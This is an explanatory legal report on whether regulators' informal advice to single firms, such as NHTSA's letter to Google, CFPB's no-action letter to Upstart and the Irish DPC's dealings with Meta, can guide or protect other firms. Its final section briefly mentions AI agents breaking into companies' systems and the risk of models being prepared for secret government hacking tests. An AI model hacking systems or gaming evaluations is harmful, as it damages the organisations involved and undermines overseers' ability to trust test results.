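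A firm that wants to rely on advice given to another firm should look for a statement general enough to cover its own case and clear enough to plan around. The ICO's advice to Business H, the accessibility company, on dyslexia-friendly formatting comes fairly close to this. A rival that offers the formatting and stores nothing about users' conditions would have a reasonable argument, at least for the period before the ICO changed its view. But the argument would probably still fail, because the disclaimers limit the advice to the firm that asked.

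A company that relied on the ICO's published answer to another firm might receive a lower fine even if it fails to hold the ICO to that answer. When the ICO sets a fine, it must consider whether the breach was deliberate or careless. A company that kept a copy of the answer and a note comparing its own product with the facts in it could show that it had tried to comply.

### Legitimate expectations in the EU

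EU courts hold a regulator to its advice only if the firm received precise, unconditional and consistent assurances from an authorised and reliable source. The assurances must also comply with the law, so an official cannot give a firm the right to ignore a clear provision of EU legislation. National courts apply the same test when a case falls under EU law, as a dispute about an AI sandbox normally would.

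In *Schenker* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that neither legal advice nor a national competition authority's decision could protect a group of Austrian freight companies from a fine for breaking EU competition law. The companies had fixed prices for years. An Austrian court had classed their arrangement as a minor cartel allowed under national law, and a law firm had told them it was lawful. The Court of Justice reasoned that a national authority with no power to declare that a company had complied with EU law could not give the company a legitimate expectation that it had.

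The same reasoning could hurt a firm that relies on its exit report after leaving an AI sandbox. Because leaving a sandbox is not an approval, a favorable exit report is unlikely to count as an unconditional assurance about the finished product. While the firm is in the sandbox, the statutory exemption from fines protects it much better than this doctrine would.

A follower is relying on an assurance given to another firm about that firm's system. To hold the authority to its advice, the follower would need to find a general statement in the published report, such as the authority's view that a recruiter who reads each rejected application provides enough human oversight for this type of software. If the authority published a disclaimer beside that statement, a court would probably not treat it as unconditional. The follower's most realistic use of the report is as evidence of good faith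 when an authority sets the size of a fine.

The table shows both firms' position in each legal system, assuming the regulator's advice was informal and came with a disclaimer.

| | The firm that asked | A firm that read the published version |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Estoppel almost certainly fails. A statute may provide a defence, lack of fair notice may remove a penalty, and one appeals court will review the withdrawal of a no-action letter. | It can use the fair-notice argument and any statute that covers similar firms. If it asks for the same treatment and the agency refuses, it may have an argument based on *IBM*. |
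| United Kingdom | It needs a clear and unqualified assurance given after full disclosure, which a disclaimer normally rules out. | It needs general guidance that clearly covers its own facts. A case study limited to the requester will rarely be enough, but may support a smaller fine. |
| European Union | It needs precise and unconditional assurances from an authority with the power to give them. An AI sandbox participant is also exempt from fines under the AI Act if it follows the authority's guidance in good faith. | It has no exemption and will rarely be able to show an unconditional assurance. The report may help to show good faith. |

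## What do anonymised summaries leave out, and who gains from it?

A firm that copies advice given to another firm can rarely hold the regulator to it, so its safety depends mostly on how closely its own facts match the requester's. It can compare only the facts it learns about, and four filters limit these:

- Some firms never ask, so the regulator has no answer to publish about products like theirs.
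- Firms that do ask choose which facts to describe.
- The firm and the regulator keep some of those facts confidential.
- Lawyers and consultants who worked on a request know what the summary omits, but other readers do not.

The filters need different remedies, because even if a regulator published its answers in full, it would learn nothing from them about the firms that never asked for advice.

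### What one missing fact can cost

In the invented hiring case, suppose the employer that asked for advice receives 1,000 applications. Its software marks 300 for rejection, 40 of them wrongly, which is 4% of all applicants. The recruiter reads all 300 and overturns 30. If she is right every time, wrongful rejections fall to 10, or 1% of applicants.

The regulator accepts the software because of her work. But this time it leaves her out of the summary and writes only that an employer may use this kind of software to screen candidates.

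A hundred other employers read the summary and use the same software on 1,000 applicants each. Sixty have a recruiter who does the same job, and together they wrongly reject 600 people. The other 40 see no need for one and wrongly reject 1,600. If all the employers had checked, the total would have been 1,000 instead of 2,200.

The extra 1,200 is the number of employers without a review (40), times the applicants each one screens (1,000), times the difference the review makes (3 percentage points). If any of these is close to zero, the omission does little harm. For example, if another law already required employers to have someone read the rejected applications, and all 100 obeyed it, the total would be 1,000 whether or not the regulator had mentioned the recruiter.

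It is also possible that the 40 employers would have skipped the review whatever the regulator wrote. In that case, the 1,200 people would still have lost out, but not because of the summary.

### Which firms ask

Marc Galanter's 1974 article "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead" is the best-known account of how experience helps people use the law. *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, by Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer, describes it as an attempt to explain the results of trials by the structure of the legal system. Galanter divided the parties into "one-shotters", who seldom deal with the law, and "repeat players", who deal with it often. One-shotters tend to have few resources, as Advicenow's *Why the "haves" come out ahead* notes. According to *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"* (2024), repeat players can "play for rules", which means caring about the rule a case produces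 as well as who wins it.

Galanter was writing about courts, but the same strategy could work with informal advice. Unlike a start-up with a single product, a company with five hiring products could choose to ask first about the one with the most careful human review. If the regulator published a favourable answer in general terms, the company could use it to defend the other four.

Lempert questioned the theory in *A Classic at 25*. He thought nobody had yet shown that repeat playing is important in litigation, or even that the "haves" come out ahead there. Most applicants to the DRCF's Hub were small or micro businesses, which also suggests that large companies need not dominate a free advice service.

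Gillian Hadfield's 1992 argument applies to firms of any size. As Rubin summarises it in a survey of law and economics, judges see only a biased sample of possible cases, and the existing rules affect which ones they see. Hadfield concluded that judges can't steer the law towards efficient rules even if they want to.

A regulator that gives advice has a similar problem. Employers with careful recruiters have good reason to ask about their hiring software, because they expect a favourable answer, while employers that approve rejections in batches have good reason to keep quiet. After a few requests, officials might come to think careful review is normal and hardly worth mentioning, which is one way the summary in the example could have lost its most important fact.

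Schauer, in the University of Chicago Law Review, questions the more basic assumption that people make better rules when they have a real dispute in front of them. He suggests that concrete cases may distort rule-makers' judgment more often than they improve it.

Regulators are better placed than judges to correct for this, because they can gather evidence themselves. The ICO did so for its findings on automated hiring, but the employers it spoke to had also volunteered, so meaningful human review may be even rarer than those findings suggest.

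A regulator can also publish its refusals. Since July 2019 the Dutch tax authority has published an anonymised summary of each new tax ruling on a cross-border arrangement. According to the OECD, when it rejects a request, it publishes a summary explaining why. Bolink's *An In-Depth Analysis of Published Anonymized APA and APA Request Summaries* examines the 66 summaries from the first year that dealt with pricing between companies in the same group. The authority agreed to 38 of the requests, companies withdrew 16, and the authority rejected or did not finish processing the other 12. If it had published only its agreements, readers would have missed 42% of the cases, including most of the evidence about what it would not accept.

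### Facts that nobody had to give

Firms that ask for advice also influence which facts the regulator considers. In Belgium, tax officials issued a series of rulings without establishing a fact that the law required.

A 2004 Belgian law was meant to stop two countries from taxing the same profit. Suppose a Belgian company overcharges a foreign company in the same group, so that some of the Belgian company's profit belongs to the foreign one. If the foreign company's taxable profit also includes that amount, the law lets Belgium reduce the Belgian company's taxable profit to match. Officials could apply the law only if there was a specific cross-border dealing on terms that independent companies would not have agreed to.

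Officials used this law to give 66 rulings to 55 companies between 2004 and 2014. They estimated the profit each company would make and the profit an average independent company would make in its place, and exempted the difference from tax. At the companies' request, they did this without working out the right price for any particular dealing. If the estimates were €10 million and €6 million, for example, the company would pay no tax on 40% of its actual profit for the next five years. Officials argued that the extra profit came from the advantages of belonging to a large group.

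*Opinion of Advocate General Kokott* (2026), which advised the EU's Court of Justice on one company's appeal, found that this practice plainly contradicted the wording of the law. Officials had granted the reductions whether or not there was any cross-border dealing. By 2026, nobody had established how far the company had agreed prices with foreign members of its group. The companies had proposed a calculation method that did not require this fact, and officials had accepted it.

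Companies in multinational groups could choose to pay tax on a smaller, hypothetical profit, while an independent Belgian company had to pay tax on everything it earned. The Brussels Times' *EU court rules €700 million Belgian tax exemption scheme illegal* reports that, according to the EU's General Court, the scheme also excluded companies that had decided not to invest, centralise activities or create jobs in Belgium.

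### When 66 answers amount to one rule

In January 2016 the European Commission decided that the Belgian rulings were illegal state aid and ordered Belgium to recover the money. It treated them as a single aid scheme, so it did not have to analyse each company's tax affairs separately. The General Court annulled the decision in 2019 because it did not think the rulings formed a scheme.

The Court of Justice disagreed in September 2021. According to the accountancy firm PwC, an aid scheme must meet three conditions: an act must allow the authorities to give aid to individual companies, the authorities must need no further measures to do so, and the act must define the companies in a general and abstract way. The 2004 law could not be that act on its own, because it did not provide for the exemption. But International Tax Review's *CJEU sets aside 2019 decision in Belgian state aid case* explains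 that, in the court's view, a sample of 22 of the 66 rulings could show that officials had taken a "systematic approach". Officials had consistently granted the exemption to companies that met their requirements.

This is the clearest case in Europe of a court treating answers to single firms almost as a general rule. A single ruling would have looked like an adjustment to one company's circumstances, so a reader could hardly have found the rule in it. The pattern appeared when someone compared many rulings.

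Publication alone did not stop the practice, which lasted ten years. Bolink reports that Belgium has had to publish its advance rulings in anonymised form since 2003, before the practice began. But until 2015 it could publish several rulings together as one collective decision, which may have made the pattern harder to see. Belgium's finance minister also answered several parliamentary questions about how officials applied the law, so the practice was not exactly secret.

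The case then went back to the General Court, which in September 2023 dismissed 29 challenges from companies that had benefited from the scheme, according to KPMG's *Latest CJEU, EFTA and ECHR*. Several appealed again. On 26 March 2026 Kokott recommended that the Court of Justice uphold the finding of illegal aid. KPMG's *CJEU Advocate General opinion on compatibility of Belgian excess profit ruling scheme* (2026) reports her view that the companies could not claim legitimate expectations, because their rulings were so clearly inconsistent with the law. If the judges agree, even firms that received a formal answer will have to give up what they gained from it.

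Kokott sided with the companies on one point. Bloomberg Tax's *ECJ Adviser Mostly Backs EU's Voiding of Belgian Tax Break* (2026) notes that in three of her seven opinions she wanted to limit recovery from companies that had not benefited directly. In the appeal by Magnetrol and others, she proposed overturning the part of the judgment that let Belgium recover the money from the wider corporate groups. Her opinions do not bind the court, and in the summer of 2026 Loyens & Loeff's *EU Tax Alert* was still covering them and had no final judgment to report.

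Even a final judgment against the companies would give limited help to outsiders affected by other regulators' advice. Kokott thinks EU courts should reject a country's reading of its own tax law only if it is implausible. She relies partly on a 2023 judgment about Luxembourg, in which the Court of Justice said the Commission must normally accept a country's interpretation if it fits the words of the law. Courts might therefore accept a reading that stretched a vague law for a few companies. State-aid law also concerns advantages that come from the state or its resources, so it would probably not cover a regulator that was too lenient about hiring software.

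### What the Dutch summaries leave out

The Dutch government announced its summaries in November 2018. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch government gets tough on tax rulings, goes public with info* (2018) reports that the government also set tougher conditions for rulings, to weed out thousands of shell companies. The law firm Stibbe expected the summaries to give other taxpayers further guidance.

The government had considered publishing the rulings with the names removed, as Belgium does. It decided against this because officials would also have to remove confidential business information, and what remained would contain little information. This is a reasonable argument, and the US ruling on steel storage racks, which has a letter in place of the load they could bear, shows the problem. But the letter at least lets readers see that a number is missing, while a summary can leave it out without anyone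 noticing.

The tax inspector and the company draft each summary together, in a fixed format that covers the facts, the question, the relevant law and the reasons for the conclusion. The authority aims to publish it within three weeks of signing the ruling, and Bolink found that it comfortably met this target. He also thought that nobody could trace any of the 66 summaries to a particular company.

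These 66 cases concerned advance pricing agreements, which settle how much profit a company should report from its dealings with other members of its group. The company usually looks up the profit margins of similar independent businesses and ranks them. In most of the agreements, it then had to use the middle figure (the median) or one close to it.

The authority almost never published the median. Instead, it gave the lower and upper quartiles. In one case these were 2.5% and 4% of sales, a difference of €1.5 million a year in taxable profit for a company with annual sales of €100 million. A competitor reading the summary would learn that the authority had accepted the median but not what it was, so the competitor could not check whether its own research had produced a similar figure.

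Bolink thinks the authority could publish the median without identifying anyone, and in a few cases it did, so confidentiality doesn't seem to explain the omission. He found no official explanation, but suspects that officials want to stop companies in different circumstances from demanding the same figure. If so, leaving out the median keeps the authority free to treat the next company differently.

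Officials may leave a company's median out of a summary to keep other companies from copying it. That aim is legitimate, since the number may be quite wrong for them, but officials could achieve it by publishing the number with a warning. Readers who assume that every omission protects a trade secret will misunderstand the reason for this one.

Missing information can also make it hard to tell whether the authority has been consistent. Two of the summaries concerned companies that sold products and also did research for their group. The company with the range of 2.5% to 4% could calculate its profit for both activities as a percentage of sales. The other had to use a percentage of sales for selling and a percentage of costs for research, an approach Bolink thought fitted the official guidelines better. The difference might be justified if the first company did very little research, but the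 summaries omitted the number of staff working on each activity.

Refusals could be just as uninformative. One company asked whether the interest rate on a loan from a foreign member of its group was acceptable. The authority replied that it could not yet give certainty. Its published rules mentioned no such restriction, and the summary gave no reason and no indication of whether the position might change.

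Other summaries were useful to later companies. The authority refuses to give certainty about dealings with group companies in listed low-tax countries, but one summary showed that it had left such a dealing out of an agreement and covered the rest. Without that summary, a cautious reader might have thought that one such dealing ruled out any agreement. Before 2019, companies had only a note describing 11 typical situations, so the summaries were a clear improvement.

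### What advisers know

Bolink is a useful guide to these documents partly because he advises on pricing within corporate groups at the law firm Houthoff and has experience of obtaining agreements. He knows, for example, that officials generally insist on the median, although neither the international guidelines nor the Dutch decree on pricing requires it. A company with only the official texts could reasonably prepare a request using a figure from the lower end of the range. His article makes this knowledge public, but in a specialist tax journal.

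Advisers have to keep their clients' information secret, but they can still use what they learn from one client to help the next. Suppose a lawyer has handled ten requests about hiring software, and each time officials asked how often the recruiter overturned the software's decision. She can tell her eleventh client to measure this without revealing anything about the other ten. An employer that has only the published summary may never think to do so.

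This makes Galanter's theory harder to apply, because the client may be a one-shotter while the lawyer is a repeat player. A small company can therefore buy the experience it lacks, if it can afford the fees. The Dutch authority partly reduces this disadvantage by letting small businesses ask officials to research comparable companies for them, as long as suitable public data exist.

Experts can also use a summary to find out the least a company has to do. To keep out shell companies, the Dutch authority will discuss a ruling only if the company's group has enough relevant employees in the Netherlands. It refused to give a ruling to one company that borrowed and lent money within its group and hired all its staff from unrelated firms.

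Bolink compared this refusal with the authority's published examples. In one acceptable example, a company got all its staff from another Dutch company in its group. In another, a company employed five of its 50 workers directly and hired the rest from an agency. He thought the lender might qualify by hiring a single employee, even if it did not strictly need one. He called the extra cost "the price a Dutch taxpayer has to pay" for certainty.

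He acknowledged that officials also consider what the staff do and how much money passes through the company, so one employee might not be enough. He also doubted that pure lending within a group should count as the business activity the rules require. His study gives no sign that any company hired someone purely to pass the test, but one that did would resemble the rival whose recruiter clicks through batches of rejections. In both companies, the person the regulator asked for would do little of the intended work.

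More detail would not necessarily close this gap. If officials published a minimum number of employees, some companies would hire exactly that many. Explaining why the employees matter would help more, for example because someone in the Netherlands should be making the lending decisions. In the hiring case, the regulator could explain that the recruiter matters because she reads the applications and can change the result. An employer would then find it harder to claim to have met the condition with a recruiter who did neither.

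Publication probably still makes access fairer. Without the summary, only the adviser who had handled the lender's request, and perhaps a few colleagues, would have known about the refusal. The published summary lets any company work out the same plan, as well as any member of parliament who wants to stop it.

### Does publication put firms off?

The main argument for confidentiality is that firms will not ask for advice if the answer exposes their plans. The regulator would then hear less about new products and have fewer answers to publish in any form. The concern is real for the maker of the hiring software, because its method of deciding which applications need a second look may be the main reason customers choose it over a competitor.

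There is little evidence that anonymised publication has this effect. Bolink could identify a reason for most of the 16 Dutch withdrawals:

| Reason for withdrawing | Number of companies |
|---|---|
| The planned transaction did not go ahead | 4 |
| The company did not have a sufficient economic link with the Netherlands | 3 |
| The authority would not give certainty on the subject | 2 |
| The pandemic made future results too uncertain | 2 |
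| The request concerned dealings with a listed low-tax country | 1 |
| The company had not given enough information | 1 |
| The new procedure would take too much time and effort | 1 |

None of these companies blamed publication, although the one that complained about the new procedure may have been thinking partly of the work of drafting a summary. The table does not include companies that never applied, which are the ones publication would be most likely to deter.

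Other schemes have attracted plenty of requests despite publication. US partnerships sent the IRS more than 30 requests in 2013, knowing it would publish its rulings with the names removed. Belgian companies asked for their profit exemptions when the law already required anonymous publication.

But these companies had a lot to gain. If the Belgian scheme was worth €700 million, it averaged nearly €13 million for each of the 55 companies. A start-up seeking informal advice about a chatbot, with no legal protection attached, may be put off much more easily. The DRCF attracted 30 applications without offering a veto over its case studies, but nobody knows how many it would have attracted with one.

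Publishing a vague summary can still be better than publishing nothing. Suppose that without any guidance, 70 of the 100 employers in the hiring example would have no human review, and the 100 together would wrongly reject 3,100 people. If 30 of the 70 started checking properly after reading a vague sentence about human review, the total would fall to 2,200. If all 70 did so after reading a full explanation, it would fall to 1,000. The vague summary would spare 900 people, compared with 2,100 for the full explanation.

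This defence of partial publication works only if the regulator mentions the review. If the regulator left it out, and employers that already had recruiters decided they no longer needed them, publishing nothing would have been better.

EU governments have agreed on a sensible compromise for tax rulings. Under 2016 guidelines, which Bolink describes, a country should publish any ruling that could also apply to other taxpayers in a similar situation. If confidentiality prevents this, the country should publish the conclusions as updated guidance or in more general terms.

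An AI regulator could do the same in most cases. For example, it could write that its answer depended on a person reading every rejected application and having the power to overturn the result, without revealing how the software works. In an EU sandbox, it would still need the firm's agreement to publish the full exit report.

The difficult cases are those where the deciding fact is a trade secret. If the hiring software was acceptable only because of a confidential method of choosing applications for a second look, the regulator could not describe that method. It could still say that its answer depended on an unpublished feature, and that employers without their own advice should not assume the answer covered them. Some would then send in their own questions, and answering them would take staff time. But in the example, each employer that uses the software without a review wrongly rejects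 30 more people for every 1,000 it screens.

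## Have answers given to single AI developers become general rules?

Some regulators have answered AI developers publicly and by name, so outsiders can see what became of those answers. In 2016 the US road-safety agency told Google that software could be a car's "driver", but left most of Google's problem to formal rule-making. The US consumer finance bureau promised not to act against the AI lender Upstart for discrimination, and the promise ended when Upstart wanted to change its software. The Irish data-protection regulator's dealings with Meta came closest to producing a general rule. A German court cited the regulator's position within days, and LinkedIn accepted similar conditions later the same year. The regulator now publishes general statements about training AI on personal data.

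### Google's car without a steering wheel

Car manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve cars before they go on sale, but it tests vehicles to enforce the standards. In November 2015 Google asked the agency how to certify a car with no steering wheel or pedals. Google had left them out because it feared that passengers would try to override the software and make the car less safe. But many standards required controls, mirrors or warning lights to suit "the driver", and the regulations defined the driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control.

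To get around this, Google suggested that the agency could ignore the references to a driver, treat the software as the driver, or treat the front left seat as the driver's seat even though nobody could drive from it. NHTSA (2016) replied that it would treat the software as the driver for most purposes. It reasoned that if no occupant could drive the car, the driver was "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

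Google's car was still not legal, because one standard required a foot control for the brakes and the car had none. Google argued that the car would stop safely without one, but NHTSA replied that it could not use an interpretation to overrule the plain words of a standard.

In other cases the wording was flexible enough, but the agency had no way to check whether the car complied. For example, it agreed that the car could provide the rear view to its software instead of a person. But it had no test of whether sensors inform software as well as mirrors inform a human driver, and it would not treat the car as compliant until it had one. In the meantime, Google could apply for exemptions if it could show that its design was equally safe.

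NHTSA wrote that its interpretations were "confined to the specific facts and circumstances" in Google's letter and could change if new facts emerged. Korosec (2016) was less careful, opening *The Artificial Intelligence in Google's Self-Driving Cars Now Qualifies as Legal Driver* with the general rule that a car's legal driver "doesn't always have to be human". According to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016), Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx called the interpretation significant but said manufacturers still had to prove that their vehicles met the safety standards.

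A competitor could not safely assume that its own software would count as the driver. NHTSA had relied on the fact that nobody in Google's car could drive it, which would not be true of, for example, a car with a steering wheel that folded away.

But parts of the letter did not depend on Google's facts. NHTSA agreed that no federal standard expressly required a steering wheel, and said that the brake standard required a foot control. Any manufacturer could check both statements against the published standards. NHTSA's refusals were in some ways more useful to competitors than its concessions, because most of the refusals followed from the standards' wording or the lack of a test, which would affect other driverless cars too.

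Competitors could also read an unusually full record of the exchange. Google had attached two tables of provisions it wanted interpreted, and NHTSA published each request beside its answer. In two places, NHTSA answered that it did not understand what Google was asking.

NHTSA acknowledged that rule-making could be too slow for fast-changing technology, but held that an interpretation could only explain an existing rule. It said it would consider changing the definition of "driver" and identified, standard by standard, where it would need new wording or tests. The IRS, by contrast, answered partnerships' requests for years before it paused its answers to write a regulation. NHTSA could more easily tell when it had reached the limit of interpretation, because "foot control" is much less ambiguous than a list of undefined activities in the tax code.

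### Why Upstart gave up its letter

Upstart provides banks with an online lending platform. Its model uses AI and unconventional data about applicants to determine who gets an unsecured loan and at what price. US law bans lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race or sex, and a model can produce discriminatory results even if nobody designed it to.

In 2017, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gave Upstart the first no-action letter it had ever issued, according to Assas (2022) in *Fintech Legal Report*. It gave Upstart another in 2020. Consumer Finance Monitor (2022) describes the terms of the second letter. While it was in force, the bureau would not take action against Upstart for discriminating against loan applicants, discouraging people from applying, or engaging in unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. In return, Upstart had to tell the bureau about any significant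 change to its model before making it.

On 13 April 2022, Upstart said it intended to add a significant number of new variables to its model. The CFPB wanted time to examine them, and Upstart then asked the bureau to end its no-action letter. The CFPB explained that ending the letter would let Upstart change its model without the bureau's review and approval. Orrick's *CFPB grants financial services company’s request to end no action letter* (2022) reports that Upstart said it needed to keep its models accurate during a period of significant economic change. The bureau ended the letter on 8 June.

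This shows a difficulty with giving advice on AI products. The investor who asked the SEC about selling her shares planned a sale that would soon be over, but Upstart asked about a product it expected to keep changing. It gave up valuable protection because it thought that waiting for the bureau each time it changed the product would hurt it more than losing the protection.

A regulator could partly avoid this by giving its view on how a firm changes its model. For example, it could accept updates if the lender tested each one for discrimination and stopped using any version that failed. Such a letter might last longer and would be more useful to other lenders, which could copy the testing procedure without knowing Upstart's variables.

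The bureau's actual promise was of little use to Upstart's competitors because it covered only Upstart. Upstart's platform was also proprietary, so a competitor could not easily have checked whether its own model was similar.

Assas reports that at around the same time, the bureau issued a circular reminding all lenders that anti-discrimination law applies to AI credit models, including the duty to explain a refusal to the applicant. In the letter, the bureau had promised one company that it would not enforce parts of this law, and the circular did not extend that promise to other lenders.

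ICBA's *CFPB terminates Upstart no-action letter* (2022), a note from a bankers' association, presents the end of Upstart's letter as part of a wider change of direction at the bureau, which had recently opened an Office of Competition and Innovation. The bureau's announcement described no-action letters as giving individual companies "special regulatory treatment", which suggests that the bureau had lost enthusiasm for them. But Upstart asked for the letter to end, so the case is poor evidence that a regulator had changed its mind about a particular product.

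### What the Irish regulator told Meta

EU data-protection law lets a company use personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest, needs the data to pursue it, and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it planned to train its AI on what adults had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. The DPC is the lead data-protection regulator for Meta and many other technology companies with European headquarters in Ireland.

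The DPC raised concerns, and Meta paused the plan in June. In September the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, for a formal opinion on AI training. The Board issued general criteria in December. Meta's plan thus helped produce guidance for every data-protection regulator in the EU within nine months.

Meta then revised its plan. The DPC asked the other regulators for feedback and made further recommendations. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), published on 21 May, six days before the training was due to begin, listed Meta's changes, which included clearer notices to users, an easier objection form, more time to make posts private, filters on the data and the model's output, and updated risk assessments. The DPC also required Meta to report in October on how well the safeguards were working.

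Agence Europe headlined its article *DPC approves use of users’ public personal data for Meta AI training* (2025), but the DPC did not say in its statement that the training was lawful.

The list showed other companies what the DPC had considered relevant, but not which changes had been decisive. For example, a small social network that offers its users an objection form but can't afford to build filters may be fairly safe if the form was what persuaded the DPC, but not if the filters mattered just as much.

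### How much the Cologne judges relied on regulators

On 12 May 2025, a consumer association in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent order to stop Meta before it started. The court held a hearing on 22 May, the day after the DPC's statement, and rejected the request on 23 May.

The association, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, has published the judgment, which contains the judges' own long analysis. They accepted that Meta had a legitimate commercial interest in adapting its AI to regional habits. They did not think Meta could reliably achieve the same result with less intrusive methods, such as training on anonymised or artificial data.

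They then weighed this interest against the users' interests. They thought users could reasonably have expected AI training only on posts made from 26 June 2024, when Meta had originally said it would begin. For older posts, they relied mainly on users' ability to object or make their posts private. They admitted that this did not protect everyone. Someone who appears in a friend's public photo, for example, can't object on the friend's behalf.

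Regulators' views supported the judges' conclusion in several places. The judges wrote that the European Data Protection Board had developed safeguards over several months with Meta's project in mind, and they saw no reason to reject them. The DPC described a less impressive origin, in which the Board had set general criteria and Meta had adopted the safeguards after dealing with the DPC.

The judges also wrote that their assessment agreed with the DPC's legal view, and noted that the DPC had not banned the training and wanted for now to watch its effects closely. Hamburg's data-protection commissioner, who attended the hearing, had told them about the DPC's view. But he had doubts about some of the data, such as credit card numbers and car number plates, and Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, reported before the ruling that some people in Hamburg were still critical.

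The judges did much of the analysis themselves, so they would probably have reached the same result without the DPC. But they treated the DPC's decision not to intervene as a point in Meta's favour. A regulator may hold back because it thinks a plan is lawful, or because it is unsure and wants to see what happens. The DPC had told the public that it would keep assessing compliance, which is consistent with either reason.

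The ruling was also provisional. It came from urgent proceedings, in which the judges had little time and could not refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice. Their most contestable conclusion was about sensitive information on other people, such as a user's post about a friend's illness. EU law generally bans using such data, but the judges held that in this case the ban would apply only once the friend had asked for the information to be removed. They acknowledged that the court hearing a full trial might need to refer this question to the Court of Justice. Germany's federal data-protection commissioner called the decision "unbelievable", according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*.

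The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) soon told clients that the court's full reasons for the ruling contained important points of reference for all companies that want to train AI on user or customer data. A company that followed this advice would be relying on a provisional judgment about Meta, in which the judges had drawn some support from a regulator that had only decided to wait.

### From one company to the whole industry

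LinkedIn told the DPC in March 2025 that it wanted to train AI on its European members' data from early November. It too changed its plan after the DPC raised concerns. Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025) describes many of the same measures as the statement on Meta:

| | Meta, May 2025 | LinkedIn, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notices and a way to object | Yes | Yes |
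| Filters | On the data and on the model's output | To avoid sensitive information, such as posts about trade unions |
| Updated or more detailed risk assessments | Yes | Yes |
| Less data than first planned | Not mentioned | Yes, in type and time period |
| Report to the DPC | After about five months | Within five months |

LinkedIn's conditions probably resemble Meta's because the DPC asked for both. LinkedIn had presented its plan two months before the DPC published its statement about Meta, so it did not simply copy that statement. The DPC says it tries to treat all AI developers the same way, but companies that copy the published measures without contacting it have no assurance that it will be satisfied.

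The DPC worded its statement on LinkedIn more carefully than its earlier one on Meta. It wrote that it "has not approved, or found compliant" LinkedIn's training, and that it did not consider further intervention necessary "at present". The Meta statement had no such denial. The DPC may have added it because people had taken the Meta statement for an approval, but it gave no reason.

In September 2026 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) drew general lessons from its private dealings with companies. Between 2021 and 2025 it had discussed about 180 AI products with developers including Google, OpenAI, TikTok and Airbnb. Data Protection Commission (2026) announced a report on this work, which it said would serve as both a record and "guidelines for controllers". The report, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), has chapters on the legal basis for training, the right to object,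 children's data and common mistakes in companies' documents.

Combining many companies' cases lets the regulator describe a recurring problem without exposing anyone's product, which is harder to do with anonymised summaries of single cases. But firms can no longer compare their own facts with a particular company's. They may therefore learn more from the DPC's guidelines about what the regulator cares about, but less about what it would accept.

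The DPC describes its supervision as voluntary and calls it a "quasi-regulatory sandbox", but companies seem to have less choice than this implies. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the DPC had 498 supervision engagements with multinational technology companies in 2025 and started 57% of them itself. Companies that deal with the DPC year after year probably feel the same pressure to follow its recommendations that Parrillo found among American firms.

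The Data Protection Commission (DPC) went further on 4 December 2026 with its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), which concerns tools that connect to a person's email or messages and act on their behalf. Several companies had planned to train their models on private messages obtained through these tools. The DPC secured commitments that they would not, and told the public that such training "is not compliant with the GDPR", the EU's main data-protection law.

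This is the clearest example of private discussions turning into a general rule for AI. The DPC had been talking to the companies for only a few weeks. It published its conclusion as a statement about the law, without naming the companies or describing their plans. A developer outside the talks can easily understand what the DPC now expects.

A prohibition also carries little risk of creating a loophole, since a firm can't use it to defend a product. But the DPC left some questions open, such as whether its conclusion would change if everyone in a conversation had agreed to the training. The companies gave way before the DPC had to make a formal decision, so no court has examined its view. To challenge that view, another developer would probably have to go ahead with the training and wait for the DPC to act.

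Legislators have debated the wider question more openly. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the European Commission proposed letting companies rely on legitimate interest for AI training under certain conditions. In April 2026 the member states opposed adding this to the GDPR. The law firm Noerr objected that their version moved the idea to a recital and weakened it.

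The existing general clause on legitimate interest, which the judges in Cologne applied to Meta, would remain even without a new article. The member states' position is therefore not a ban, although Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* makes it sound like one. If legislators do not settle the question, companies will still have to look to the Board's opinion, the courts and the conditions the DPC attaches to each plan.

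### Does a government test count as clearance?

A government test of an AI model could also work as an informal determination. The developer submits its model, officials report their findings, and the developer may conclude that it can go ahead. On 3 August 2026 the White House said it had finalised a framework for testing advanced US models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework is voluntary, concerns models' ability to hack, and came weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems.

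The public has seen very little of the framework. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the government had not disclosed the document, the measures testers would use, or when companies would start using the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) later found that the White House still had not released the document. Without it, outsiders can't tell what testers will report to a developer, whether a bad result will have consequences, or whether officials will treat a completed test as permission to release the model.

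Tests have an advantage over the letters and case studies described so far because testers examine the model itself. A regulator that gives written advice usually relies on the firm's description, which could leave out or play down an ability that testers could find.

But the result applies only to the model and abilities that officials tested. It would be no evidence about a competitor's model, and perhaps little evidence about the next version of the same one, as with Upstart's letter. Customers who hear that the government has tested a model may also assume that it is safe in general, even though officials looked only at hacking.

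The pass mark that officials accept for one model could become a general rule. Suppose they give a model 100 hacking tasks and raise no objection when it completes 30. Its developer will probably treat 30 as acceptable next time. If the result stays secret, a competitor whose model completes 25 may delay its release unnecessarily, and one whose model completes 60 may not realise that officials would worry.

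There are good reasons to keep the tasks secret, because developers could prepare their models for them and attackers might learn from them. But the government could publish what a completed test means, who sees the result and what officials may do about it without revealing any task. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the related argument that people should not have to accept important AI outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

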